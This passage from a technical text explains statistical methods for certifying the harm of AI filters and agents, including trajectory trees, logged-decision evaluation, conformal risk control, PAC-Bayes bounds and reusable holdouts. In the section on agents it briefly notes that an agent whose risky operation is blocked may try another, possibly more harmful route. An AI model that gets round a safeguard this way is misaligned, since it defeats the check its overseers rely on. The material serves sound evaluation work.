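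*Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999) describes this as a problem of reusing data. In classification, every labelled example gives feedback on every rule, but runs of one policy may reveal little about another, since the two may soon choose different actions. Testers with a simulator can run each policy separately, but 1,000 policies at 2,120 runs each would need 2.12 million runs, and an infinite class would need infinitely many. The uniform guarantee for an infinite class also requires a fixed set of cases on which every policy has a definite harm score, which separate runs don't provide.

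### Trajectory trees

Kearns and colleagues solve this with a simulator that testers can call from any state of the environment. Given a state and an action, it draws the next state, the agent's next observation and the harm done at that step. The simulator may track facts that the policy does not observe. In their lift example, it records how long each passenger has waited, while the controller receives only the buttons people have pressed.

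To build a trajectory tree, testers start from the initial state and call the simulator once for each possible action. They repeat this from each resulting state until the tree is H steps deep. Any policy follows one path through the tree, and its score is the total harm along that path, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

With two steps and two actions, a tree has four paths. Suppose the harm is 0.9 for going ahead twice, 0.4 for going ahead and then asking, 0.1 for asking and then going ahead, and 0 for asking twice. Six simulator calls are enough to score every possible policy on this tree. Each tree now counts as one case, and each policy has a function that gives its harm on any tree.

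For any one policy, the scores on different trees are independent and have the correct expected value, because the distribution of trees stays the same if the simulator first draws the path this policy takes and then fills in the other branches. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound therefore apply as before. The number of trees needed for K policies equals the number of requests needed for K filters, which is 2,120 when K is 1,000.

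For an infinite class, Kearns and colleagues count score patterns. If two policies have different harm on a tree, they must choose different actions at some node. The number of different lists of scores on n trees is therefore at most the number of ways in which the class can assign actions to the nodes. With two actions, each policy is a yes/no function of everything the agent has observed so far, so the class has a VC dimension d. The n trees contain n(2ᴴ − 1) nodes at which a policy has to decide, and Sauer's lemma limits the number of assignments to

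(en(2ᴴ − 1)/d)ᵈ.

The number of nodes doubles with every step, but the sample size depends on the logarithm of this expression, which grows by only about d ln 2 per step. The resulting theorem requires a number of trees of order

(1/ε²)(Hd + ln(1/δ)).

The number of states in the environment does not appear in it, so the environment can be arbitrarily complicated.

Suppose the file assistant decides whether to ask by comparing a weighted sum of ten features with a cut-off, which gives dimension 11. As with filters that only answer or refuse, the classical VC bound also holds for graded harm, and the condition on n is

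nε²/8 ≥ ln(4/δ) + d ln(2en(2ᴴ − 1)/d).

| Steps (H) | Trees needed (d = 11) | Simulator calls for one full tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 447,000 | 2 |
| 10 | about 707,000 | 2,046 |
| 20 | about 962,000 | 2.1 million |
| 50 | about 1.71 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |

Going from 1 step to 50 multiplies the number of trees by less than four, but makes each full tree impossibly large.

The method also works for policies that act at random. The tree then stores a random number between 0 and 1 at each node, and the policy goes ahead if that number is at most its probability of going ahead. The pseudo-dimension of these probabilities replaces d. For more than two actions, Kearns and colleagues encode each action as a series of yes/no choices. An agent with 16 actions makes four such choices per step, so ten steps count as 40.

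### Building only the branches that policies reach

Testers rarely need full trees. Kearns and colleagues suggest building each branch only when a policy reaches it, so that scoring one policy on one tree takes H calls. For 1,000 policies, 2,120 trees and 20 steps, that is at most about 42 million calls, compared with 4.4 billion for full trees. The guarantee still covers policies nobody has run, because testers could fill in the missing branches later. Testers have to store the branches they have built, so that two policies that have taken the same actions on the same tree get the same results.

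How much of a tree the policies can reach depends on the class. If the file assistant may ask for confirmation at most once in 20 steps, only 21 sequences of actions are possible, and a tree containing all of them takes 230 calls instead of 2.1 million. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a measure of this reach called spanning capacity, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in a class can reach at any one step of any deterministic environment. For the assistant that asks at most once, the spanning capacity is 21.

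*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the spanning capacity C determines how many simulator samples it takes to find a nearly best policy, up to factors that depend on H and on the logarithm of the number of policies K. The paper obtains its upper bound, of order (HC/ε²) ln(K/δ), from trajectory trees with minor changes.

Some classes have no such structure. Jia and colleagues quote a 2016 lower bound on the number of samples needed to find a nearly best policy. For the worst class, it grows with the smallest of three numbers: the number of action sequences, the number of policies, and the number of state-action pairs. The bound also limits uniform guarantees, because accurate estimates of every policy's harm are enough to pick a nearly best one.

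The number of runs needed also depends on whether testers can return to an earlier state. If they can only start each run from the beginning, some classes with a small spanning capacity need more runs than any polynomial in the relevant quantities. For a software agent, this is a reason to save snapshots of the environment during a run.

### Fixing the random numbers in advance

A simulator usually gets its randomness from a random number generator. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published a method for testers who can choose those random numbers. The next state is then a fixed function of the current state, the action and one random number. Kearns and colleagues had announced the idea in a footnote, noting that it requires a much stronger kind of simulator than their own.

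Testers draw a list of H random numbers for each case and run every policy with the same lists. A list determines what would follow any sequence of actions, so it can replace a tree with 2ᴴ paths while storing only H numbers. With two actions, the counting argument for trees also applies to lists, so about 962,000 lists are enough for the 20-step file assistant. Each policy takes 20 simulator calls per list. The lower bound still applies to the total number of calls, because testers must rerun the simulator for every policy they score.

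An agent that chooses a steering angle or a payment has infinitely many actions, so its tree would have infinitely many branches and the counting argument would fail. For such agents, Ng and Jordan assumed that the class has a finite pseudo-dimension and that the system is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the state or the policy's settings has at most a proportional effect on the next step.

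*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) also applies shared randomness to language models, using the same random numbers to draw tokens from several models. On benchmark data sets, this led to the same conclusions as independent sampling with up to 75 per cent fewer samples. The saving applies to comparisons between models, because the shared randomness partly cancels when testers subtract one score from another. It does not make the estimate of any one model's harm more precise. When people judged pairs of answers, the two sampling methods could produce different rankings of three or more models, however large the sample.

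### How simple steps combine into complex behaviour

A low pseudo-dimension is no longer enough when agents have continuous actions. Bartlett and Tewari show this with a counterexample, a class of pseudo-dimension 1.

In the example, the state is a number between −1 and 1, and the policy chooses the next state directly. Each policy has its own finite set T of starting states and a code number that identifies T. At the first step, the policy interleaves the digits of the starting state with those of the code and puts a minus sign in front. In decimal notation, a starting state of 0.35 and a code of 0.0012 give −0.30500102. At the second step, every policy follows the same rule. It separates the digits to recover the starting state and T, then moves to 1 if the starting state is in T and to 0 otherwise. The state does not change after that.

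For a single step, these policies are as simple as filters with one cut-off. Replacing one code with another shifts the result of the first step by the same amount for every positive starting state, and the second-step rule is the same for all policies, so the class cannot shatter any two states. But after two steps, the class can pick out any finite set of starting states, so its VC dimension is infinite.

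Suppose that ending at 0 is harmful, ending at 1 is harmless, and starting states come from a continuous distribution. For any sample of starting states, the class contains a policy whose set T is exactly that sample. This policy does no harm in the test but almost certainly does harm in every later run. Bartlett and Tewari prove that the problem affects every method that chooses a policy from simulations. If rewards equal the state and are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, then for any such method there is a distribution of starting states for which the chosen policy falls short of the best one by about 8.1 on average, out of a maximum possible total of 10.

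Bartlett and Tewari give a second example that they consider much less artificial than the digit trick. The first step sends special starting states to exactly 0 and all others to a point very slightly below 0. The second step leaves 0 unchanged but sends everything below it to −1. Each policy is Lipschitz continuous except for one jump at 0, and the class has a finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale. That one jump is enough to turn a negligible difference into the largest possible one. Software agents meet many jumps like this, such as a permission check that either passes or fails.

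To rule out both examples, Bartlett and Tewari limit computation. They assume that a policy has d adjustable numbers, and that choosing an action, simulating a step and scoring it each take at most τ arithmetic operations or comparisons. A whole run then takes at most 6τH operations, and the harm functions have a pseudo-dimension of at most

4d(6τH + 3).

This limit does not apply to the policies in the counterexamples, because T can be any finite set and no fixed number of operations is enough to check membership in every such set.

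The bound grows only in proportion to the number of steps and doesn't depend on the number of variables that describe the state, but it still leads to very large sample sizes. With 11 settings, 100 operations per computation and ten steps, the pseudo-dimension could be as high as 264,132, and the deviation bound that Bartlett and Tewari use would then require about 100 billion runs. If the policy includes a language model, τ also has to include the billions of operations that produce each token, even when the weights are frozen.

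Text agents have an advantage here because they choose tokens from a finite vocabulary, which limits how much information one action can carry. If there are two possible tokens and the class of next-token rules has VC dimension d, then the class of rules that map an input to the final token after T steps has VC dimension at most of order dT. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs classes that reach this limit. The rules in these classes are simple at each step but use the text so far as memory. They first write out some of their stored answers, one per step, and then give the answer that the input specifies.

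*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) shows that nearly every growth rate between constant and linear occurs for some class. It also proves that no single dimension of the next-token rules can be used to identify, in a quantitatively useful way, which classes have slower than linear growth. An auditor who knows only d therefore has to allow for linear growth.

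Their other main result, which concerns training, is more favourable. If a learner sees every intermediate token of a correct generator, the number of examples it needs does not depend on T. Recording the intermediate tokens does not bring the same reduction for a harm certificate covering the whole class, because the certificate must also cover generators that behave quite differently from the correct one.

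### Learning from logged decisions

Companies often have records of past decisions but no simulator. For one-step decisions, they can still evaluate a new policy if the old one chose at random with known probabilities. Suppose an assistant answered each borderline request with probability 0.9 and refused it with probability 0.1, and the log contains the harm that followed. To score a new policy, testers keep the cases where the new policy would have made the same choice as the assistant, divide the harm in each by the probability of that choice, and count every other case as 0. A case that the new policy would refuse has a 10 per cent chance of being kept, and its harm is then multiplied by ten, so the estimate is correct on average.

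Scores now range from 0 to 10, so Hoeffding's inequality requires 73,778 cases for a single policy instead of 738. The variance is at most 9, so Bernstein's inequality lowers this to about 27,100. If the rarer action had a probability of 0.01, the Bernstein figure would be about 297,000, since it grows roughly in proportion to one over the smallest probability. If the old policy never took some action, no amount of data from it can show what that action would have done.

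Over several steps, these probabilities multiply. Kearns and colleagues analyse logs in which the agent chose between two actions at random at every step. A given policy matches all H steps of a run with probability 1/2ᴴ, or about one in a million for 20 steps. Testers would need 2.2 billion 20-step runs to get an average of 2,120 matching runs for each of 1,000 policies.

The same approach works for infinite classes. The functions that indicate whether a policy agrees with a run have a VC dimension of order d log H, where d is the dimension of the policies. The guaranteed sample size here grows as 4ᴴ instead of 2ᴴ, because the proof estimates a probability as small as 1/2ᴴ to within a fraction ε of its size.

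Logs are more useful for evaluating small changes to the existing policy. Suppose the file assistant took its usual action with probability 0.95 at each of 20 steps. A new policy that departs from the usual action at exactly one step matches about one logged run in 53, while one that departs at five steps matches about one in 7 million.

Many companies run adaptive experiments, in which they shift users towards the option that seems to work best, so the probabilities of the other options shrink over time. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, study one-step decisions in which these probabilities fall in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of cases so far and α is between 0 and 1. For policy classes of finite dimension, earlier work had shown that the expected loss from choosing a policy from n such cases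 is of order n^((α−1)/2), and that no method has a better worst-case rate. Halving the loss therefore takes four times as many cases when the probabilities are constant and 16 times as many when α = 0.5.

Whitehouse and colleagues estimate how much better the best policy in a class is than a baseline. For each case in order, they choose the policy that looks best on the earlier cases and use reweighting to compare it with the baseline on the current case. Their estimate averages these comparisons, giving less weight to noisier ones. It is approximately normal in large samples for any α below 1, even if several policies are equally good. When they applied the method to an experiment on job assistance in Jordan, their estimates were generally more cautious than those in the original analysis but still showed that tailoring the assistance helped Syrian refugees.

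This is weaker than a uniform guarantee because the confidence interval covers the improvement from the best policy, not the harm of every policy. Its stated confidence is also exact only in the limit of large samples. The method requires the experiment to keep some randomness. Whitehouse and colleagues note that some popular adaptive algorithms let action probabilities fall to zero or shrink exponentially, so the method applies to them only if a minimum probability is imposed.

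### The share of people harmed

An intervention can improve the average outcome and still harm many people, for example by helping 60 per cent of them and hurting the other 40 per cent by the same amount. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, aim to limit the share of people who receive an intervention and have a worse outcome than they would have had without it.

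Even a perfect log does not show what share of people the intervention harms, because it records each person's outcome either with the intervention or without it, never both. When outcomes are either good or bad, the data still give an upper limit on this share. A person whom the intervention harms would have a bad outcome with it and a good outcome without it. If the probability of a good outcome is μ₁ with the intervention and μ₀ without it, the share harmed is therefore at most the smaller of 1 − μ₁ and μ₀. This upper limit can't be reduced without further assumptions, because some population that fits the data reaches it.

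Jin and Egami applied their method to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. They counted a belief score below 50 out of 100 after the conversation as a good outcome. Of the people who had that conversation, 27.4 per cent had a good outcome, compared with 10.0 per cent of those who had a neutral one, so up to 10 per cent could have been harmed. Using information about each person, such as age and initial belief, lowered the estimated limit to 3.92 per cent, still above the 2.5 per cent they chose to allow.

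The method selects who should have the conversation. It ranks people by predicted benefit relative to possible harm, then compares each new person with the earlier participants whom the conversation could have harmed, judging by their one recorded outcome. The new person has the conversation only if few of those participants rank at least as favourably. In the test group, 605 of 667 people qualified. The estimated limit on harm fell to 2.47 per cent, with a standard error of 0.94 percentage points, while the share of good outcomes fell only from 27.4 to 25.4 per cent.

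In randomised experiments, the method's guarantee holds for any sample size and carries no penalty for the complexity of the policy class. But it covers only the policy the method produces. It also limits the probability of harm averaged over all the samples researchers might have drawn, so the policy from one sample may have a probability of harm above 2.5 per cent. A harm certificate limits how often that happens.

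### Testing language-model agents in simulated environments

For a language-model agent, a case is a whole task, including the initial files, the simulated users' instructions and all random draws. Repeating a task many times does not replace sampling new tasks. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) certify a single fixed policy and treat uncertainty within each task separately from uncertainty across tasks. They use repeated runs to find a lower limit on performance in each sampled task, then use these limits to bound the probability that the policy performs well enough on a new task. One of their examples uses 250 tasks with 1,000 runs each. For average harm, Hoeffding's margin with 250 tasks is 0.086 even if testers know the average for each task exactly, whereas 738 tasks with one run each give a margin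 of 0.05.

If the developer has a fixed list of configurations, testers can do without trees by running each configuration on the same sampled tasks and applying the union bound, as they would for single requests.

Adjustable cut-offs are harder to handle for agents that act over many steps than in a one-step test. If a filter blocks a risky operation and lets the agent continue, the agent may try another route, which may be more harmful than the first. Testers therefore can't use an old run to work out what would happen under a new cut-off, and harm doesn't necessarily increase steadily with the cut-off. With 100 possible cut-offs for each of 600 combinations of prompt, temperature and tools, the union bound requires about 2,940 tasks, each run under all 60,000 settings, for a total of about 176 million runs.

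The problem disappears if the filter ends the run instead. Testers can then run the agent once without the filter, record the risk score of each operation, and work out where any cut-off would have stopped it. As long as later steps can't undo harm, a higher cut-off lets the agent do at least as much harm on every task. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality therefore covers all cut-offs at once, as in the one-step test, so about 2,020 tasks and 1.2 million runs are enough. This assumes that stopping is itself harmless, which may be false for an agent halfway through moving a database.

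A simulator also lets testers compare the same task with and without an intervention, which is impossible with logs of real users. The share of tasks that the intervention makes worse may still depend on an arbitrary choice. Suppose a simulated user succeeds half of the time with the agent's help and half of the time without it. If the simulator uses the same random number in both runs, and low numbers mean success in each, the agent never harms anyone. If low numbers mean success in one run and failure in the other, the agent harms half of all users. Testers cannot tell which version is right from real data on success rates, so it is safer to report the upper limit of 50 per cent from Jin and Egami's formula.

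Testers also have to decide how to combine harm across the steps of a run. If each of 20 steps can do up to 1 unit of harm, the total can reach 20, and estimating it to within 0.05 takes about 295,000 tasks for one policy. If they divide the total by 20, 738 tasks are enough, but a margin of 0.05 then allows an error in total harm per run as large as one fully harmful step.

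## Choosing a rule and certifying it without paying for the whole class

Most developers deploy one rule at a time. If a developer chooses a rule using some cases and then tests it once on fresh ones, Hoeffding's bound for a single rule applies, because the choice could not have depended on the fresh cases. In the running example, 738 fresh cases are enough, whether the developer picked one of ten filters or trained a new network. A uniform guarantee over every possible setting of the weights in an 8-billion-weight model would take about 18 trillion cases.

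The cases used for selection are in addition to the 738, but they have no minimum number. Using too few can lead to a poor choice of rule, but it doesn't make the certificate less reliable. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally harmful versions, the winner's measured harm of 0.44 would rise to about 0.5 on 738 fresh cases.

### What the larger sample buys

A uniform guarantee lets the developer switch to another rule in the class without new data. With the fresh-holdout method, every switch requires a new sample and uses up part of the failure probability. To certify k rules one after another with an overall failure probability of δ, testers can allow δ/k for each, which takes k ln(2k/δ)/(2ε²) cases in total. The last column of the table gives the largest k for which this total is no larger than the uniform sample.

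| Class | Uniform sample | One fresh holdout | Successive fresh holdouts for the price of the uniform sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fixed versions | 2,120 | 738 | 2 |
| Weighted sum of 10 scores, 8-bit settings | 12,900 | 738 | 10 |
| Weighted sum of 10 scores, real-valued settings | 447,000 | 738 | 243 |
| Prompts of 200 tokens | 461,000 | 738 | 250 |

For a fixed list of versions, a uniform sample requires less data than a fresh sample for each change if a developer expects to change versions even twice. For prompts, a developer would have to make about 250 certified changes before the uniform sample required less data. If an operator can adjust the filter every day without telling the testers, nobody will collect a fresh sample for each setting, so only a guarantee that covers all the permitted settings is useful.

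### Testing a shortlist

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for finding settings of a system that keep expected harm at or below a limit α, without estimating the harm of every setting to within a margin. For each setting on a list, testers calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that its expected harm is above α. The p-value is an upper bound on the probability of measuring harm this low if the hypothesis were true. If it is small enough, they reject the hypothesis and certify the setting.

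Hoeffding's inequality gives a p-value of exp(−2n(α − r)²) when measured harm r is below α. With a limit of 0.10 and measured harm of 0.05, 600 cases bring it below 0.05. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a sharper bound, also due to Hoeffding,

exp(−n [r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α))]),

or a bound based on the binomial distribution if that is smaller. The sharper bound takes into account the smaller variance of scores with a low mean, so about 180 cases are enough.

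With 1,000 settings, testers can apply the union bound and require each p-value to be below 0.05/1,000. This raises the number of cases needed to about 593, still far below the 2,120 for a uniform guarantee. Most of the reduction comes from the sharper inequality, since the same test would need 1,981 cases with the simpler p-value.

If testers can guess in advance which settings are safest, they can avoid the correction. In fixed sequence testing, they order the settings before seeing the data, for example from the strictest filter to the loosest. They then test each one at the full 0.05 level and stop at the first failure. An unsafe setting can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test. The order determines which setting that is before the data are seen, so the probability that it passes is at most 0.05, however many settings are in the sequence. About 180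 cases are then enough for any number of settings whose measured harm is at most 0.05.

The certificate is valid whatever the order of the settings, so harm doesn't have to rise steadily along the sequence. The order affects only how many settings pass. One early failure ends the test, even if every later setting is safe. Testers can guard against this by starting at 20 places in the sequence and allowing an error probability of 0.05/20 for each start, which takes about 359 cases.

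The method also handles several limits at once. If a filter has to meet one limit on harm and another on wrongful refusals, testers calculate a p-value for each and use the larger. A setting that breaks either limit can be certified only by passing the test for that limit, which happens with probability at most δ, so testers don't need to divide δ between the two.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the certified settings meet the limit simultaneously. The developer can therefore choose the most useful of them, even using the same test cases. The certificate doesn't cover settings that failed or were not on the list. Angelopoulos and colleagues also tried a uniform bound on their image-recognition and medical-expenditure tasks and found that it performed poorly. They had expected this, because obtaining a uniform bound is harder than finding some settings that meet a limit.

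### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses a cut-off using even less data, but its guarantee is weaker. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a stricter cut-off never increases harm on any case. The method adds one imaginary case with the maximum possible harm to the n real ones, then picks the loosest cut-off whose average harm over all n + 1 cases is at most α.

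With 738 cases and a limit of 0.10, total measured harm plus 1 must be at most 73.9, so the chosen filter's measured harm can be up to 0.0988 per case. Certifying a single filter with 95 per cent confidence on the same cases, using the sharper p-value above, requires measured harm of at most 0.074 per case.

The proof uses symmetry. Suppose testers also knew the harm on the next case, and picked the loosest setting with average harm of at most α over all n + 1 cases. The next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected harm under that setting is at most α. The actual method assumes the next case is as harmful as possible, so it always picks a setting at least as strict.

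This shows that harm on the next case is at most α on average. The average is over both the next case and the calibration sample (the cases used to choose the setting), as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. So, as with Jin and Egami's method, the chosen rule's harm can exceed the limit for a larger share of calibration samples than a harm certificate would allow.

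The difference shows up in an experiment on finding tumours in medical images, where the loss was the share of tumour pixels that the system missed. The limit was 0.10 and each calibration sample had 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 0.0987 with a standard deviation of 0.0114. If the losses were roughly normally distributed, about 45 per cent of the splits had a loss above the limit. Some of the spread comes from measuring the loss on only 781 images. More calibration data makes the excess smaller but not much less frequent. A second experiment, on recognising objects in photographs, used 4,000 calibration images. The standard deviation was lower, at 0.0052, but the average was 0.0996, so nearly half of the splits were probably still above the limit.

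An average guarantee may suit a regulator who oversees hundreds of separately calibrated systems and cares about their total harm. It is a poor basis for approving one system, because that system's chance of exceeding the limit may be close to a half. Testers could instead run the method with a limit of 0.005. By Markov's inequality, the chance that expected harm exceeds 0.10 would then be at most 5 per cent, but the chosen filter would have to do almost no harm on the sample.

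If harm can rise as a filter gets stricter, the method can fail by an arbitrarily large amount. One repair replaces the harm on each case with the worst harm at any setting at least as strict. This restores the guarantee but is useless when wrongful refusals count as harm. The strictest filter refuses everything, so a harmless request whose refusal counts as 0.3 harm would count as 0.3 at every cut-off. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* compares this with a second repair, which averages the harm across cases at each setting and then takes the worst average at any setting at least as strict. The resulting curve is never higher than the first repair's, but the method then compares it directly with α, without the correction for finite samples.

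*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* replaces the assumption about harm with an assumption about stability. If leaving one case out of the sample changes the average harm of the chosen setting by at most β, the guarantee holds with α + β in place of α. For arbitrary harm between 0 and 1, a grid of 101 cut-offs and 738 cases, the paper's formula gives an allowance of about 0.087. The union bound over the same grid gives a smaller margin, 0.075, and holds with 95 per cent confidence rather than only on average. Stability helps when harm changes smoothly with the setting and crosses the limit steeply at one point.

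### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, let a developer choose a rule using the test cases and pay only for how surprising the choice is. Before the test, the developer fixes a probability distribution P over the rules, called the prior. After seeing the results, she chooses another distribution Q and deploys a randomised system that draws a rule from Q for each case. In a common version of the bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every possible Q satisfies

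expected harm ≤ measured harm + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)].

Both harms are averages over rules drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average, also over rules drawn from Q, of the logarithm of the rule's probability under Q divided by its probability under P. When Q equals P, the divergence is 0 and a margin of 0.05 takes about 1,470 cases. Each additional unit of divergence adds about 200 cases.

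If Q consists of a single rule, the divergence is ln(1/p), where p is the rule's probability under P, and the bound nearly reduces to the weighted union bound for prompts. But if the weights are real-valued, each setting has probability 0 under a continuous prior, so its divergence is infinite. The developer has to spread Q out, for example by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each weight. If P uses the same noise around the original model, the divergence is D²/(2σ²), where D is how far fine-tuning moved the weights. This formula doesn't include the number of weights. About 4,070 cases are enough when D = 5σ, but about a million are needed when D = 100σ.

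The noise must be small enough to keep the model useful and large enough to keep the divergence low, and such a level may not exist. The bound also covers the randomised system, not any one model drawn from Q. *Data-driven Error Estimation* (Krishnamurthy, Lyubarskaja and colleagues, 2024) notes that an uninformative prior gives no advantage over ordinary complexity bounds, and that good priors are hard to specify. A developer who fine-tunes without using the test cases doesn't need this bound, since 738 fresh cases are enough.

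### Measuring the uniform error directly

Krishnamurthy and colleagues propose measuring the largest error in a class instead of deriving it from a dimension. Testers draw two independent samples of n cases each and measure every rule's harm on both. They subtract each rule's measured harm on the first sample from its measured harm on the second and take the largest difference over the class. Adding Hoeffding's one-sided margin for a single rule, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), gives a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ on how far any rule's expected harm exceeds its measured harm on the first sample.

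No correction for the size of the class is necessary because the argument needs Hoeffding's bound for only one rule, the one whose harm the first sample underestimates the most. Nobody knows which rule this is, but the first sample determines it completely, so it is fixed with respect to the second sample and the bound applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the limit calculated for this rule is therefore at least as large as its true error. The maximum of the limits over all rules is at least as large as this rule's limit, so it also bounds that error.

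For the earlier class that shatters 11 equally common kinds of request, the largest difference between the two samples averages about 1.78/√n, and Hoeffding's margin is 1.22/√n. Their sum reaches 0.05 at about 3,600 cases per sample, or 7,200 in total, while the classical bound for dimension 11 requires 447,000. But testers learn the margin only after the test, so they can't promise 0.05 in advance.

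Similar rules also add little to the required sample size here, because their errors are correlated. For a finite list of rules, the method is at most a constant factor worse than the union bound. However, Krishnamurthy and colleagues estimate that splitting the data makes the intervals twice as wide as those of an ideal method.

The main difficulty is finding the maximum. For filters with one cut-off, testers can check every distinct behaviour. For neural networks, Krishnmamurthy and colleagues search with gradient descent, which may miss the worst rule and so give a limit that is too low. The method also gives no useful limit for very large classes. If a class includes a network that does no harm on the first sample and full harm on the second, the limit would be above 1, which is correct for such a class.

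### Using one test set again and again

A holdout set is no longer fresh once its results influence the next rule. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who tries to predict a label from 10,000 attributes, using 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases. All the data were random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and was large enough in both sets. Her classifier was a vote among the 500 of these with the strongest correlations in the training set.

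The classifier's accuracy was over 63 per cent on both the training set and the holdout set. The holdout accuracy was 13 percentage points too high, although Hoeffding's margin for one rule fixed in advance is 1.4 points with 10,000 cases. Each check of an attribute on the holdout set was nearly harmless on its own, but together the checks selected hundreds of attributes that happened to agree with the labels of those cases.

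The analyst tested only one final classifier, but she would have built a different one with other holdout data. K must therefore include every way of choosing 500 of the 10,000 attributes and giving each a sign. The union bound then allows an error of 0.34, so an error of 0.13 is consistent with it. A developer who keeps each edit to a system prompt that happens to lower measured harm has the same problem. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes the same process in machine learning competitions, where a team's public score can keep improving while its true performance does not.

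As Dwork and colleagues point out, this problem doesn't arise if the sample is large enough for a uniform guarantee over the whole class. Otherwise, testers can limit what the developer learns. If they never show her the cases and tell her only whether each rule passed, her second rule can depend on one bit of information, her third on two bits, and so on. Over ten tests she could submit at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different rules, so the union bound requires 2,124 cases. If they tell her each score to two decimal places instead, it requires about 9,050. Ten fresh holdouts would take about 12,000 cases in total.

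The developer learns even less when failures are rare. If the developer may run up to 100 tests but has to stop after the third failure, there are 166,750 possible rules, and 3,143 cases are enough. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in a procedure called SparseValidate. These counts hold only if the developer learns nothing except whether each test passed or failed, because looking at the failed cases even once can convey far more than a few bits.

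### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed a procedure, Thresholdout, that returns numerical scores. The developer can use the training set freely, but only the procedure can access the holdout set. For each rule she submits, it compares average harm on the two sets. If the averages differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training average, so she learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the procedure stops answering.

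The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that replacing any one holdout case would barely change the probability of any sequence of answers. The developer therefore can't learn enough about the particular cases to choose a rule that fits them only by chance. This protection still applies when the holdout set is used repeatedly, because the privacy losses from successive answers add up predictably even if each question depends on earlier answers.

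In the theorem, the required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of questions and, for large budgets, roughly with the square root of the budget. A holdout set of n cases can thus be used to answer exponentially many questions in n, as long as fewer than about n² of them reveal overfitting. If the procedure has to answer every question from the holdout set, the total is limited to about n². If each question needed fresh samples, n cases would be enough for only a number of questions proportional to n. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) gives a simpler proof that stable procedures prevent overfitting, with better bounds on accuracy.

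These rates omit very large constants. With a margin of 0.05, a failure probability of 0.05, 1,000 questions and a budget of one, the explicit formula of Dwork and colleagues requires about 6.9 million cases, whereas collecting a fresh sample for each question would take 2.12 million in total. For a million questions, the formula requires about 11 million cases, far fewer than the 3.5 billion that fresh samples would require.

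Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their simulation than the proof requires, and said that the theoretical values were not meant for direct use. With 10,000 holdout cases, the procedure still prevented the overfitting described above. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one kind of analyst, and a certificate has to hold for every kind.

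Test sets often grow while developers are using them. Marchant and Rubinstein (2024), in *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data*, proved the first guarantees for this case. Their procedure adds normally distributed noise to each average and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The developer may use all earlier answers to decide what to ask and when. One term in the error bound is multiplied by the ratio of the final to the initial number of cases, so starting with a very small test set weakens the guarantee. For a margin of 0.1, 95 per cent confidence and a test set that triples in size, they calculated that the number of questions their method could answer grew with the square of the sample size, compared with growth in proportion to the sample size for fresh samples. Their method also generally did better than applying the older guarantees to each new batch of data.

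An evaluator might prefer to round scores rather than add noise, so that the same rule always gets the same score. In *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved that for every procedure without randomness, some analyst with unlimited computing power can force an error above 0.1 within about n log n questions, with probability at least 0.9. They obtained the proof with ChatGPT.

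The attack is easiest to follow for procedures that use only a question's values on the sampled cases. The analyst lists every sample the evaluator might hold and works out how the procedure would answer for each. She then asks a question that the procedure would answer high for a substantial share of these samples and low for another substantial share, so either answer rules out a constant fraction of the list. Such a question exists because she can turn a question whose answer is always near 0 into one whose answer is always near 1 by changing its value on one possible case at a time. Few samples contain any given case, so few answers change at each step, and at some step the samples must be split. She repeats this until she knows the sample, then submits a rule that is harmless on exactly those cases and harmful on all others.

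Real developers can't simulate every possible sample. Cohen and colleagues show that, against an analyst with limited computing power, a deterministic procedure can still answer about n² questions under a standard cryptographic assumption. The procedure extracts a few random bits from the sample itself and expands them with a pseudorandom generator. Ordinary rounding lacks this protection. Without further assumptions, random procedures can't answer many more than n² questions either.

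### The winner's curse in prompt search

Automated prompt search reuses test cases on a large scale. A program generates many prompts for the same model, scores them and keeps the best. The upward bias in the best score is called the winner's curse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured this with 11 open-weight language models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. They used random search and the prompt-optimisation framework DSPy, each with four budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, which gave 44 combinations of model and budget for each subject and method.

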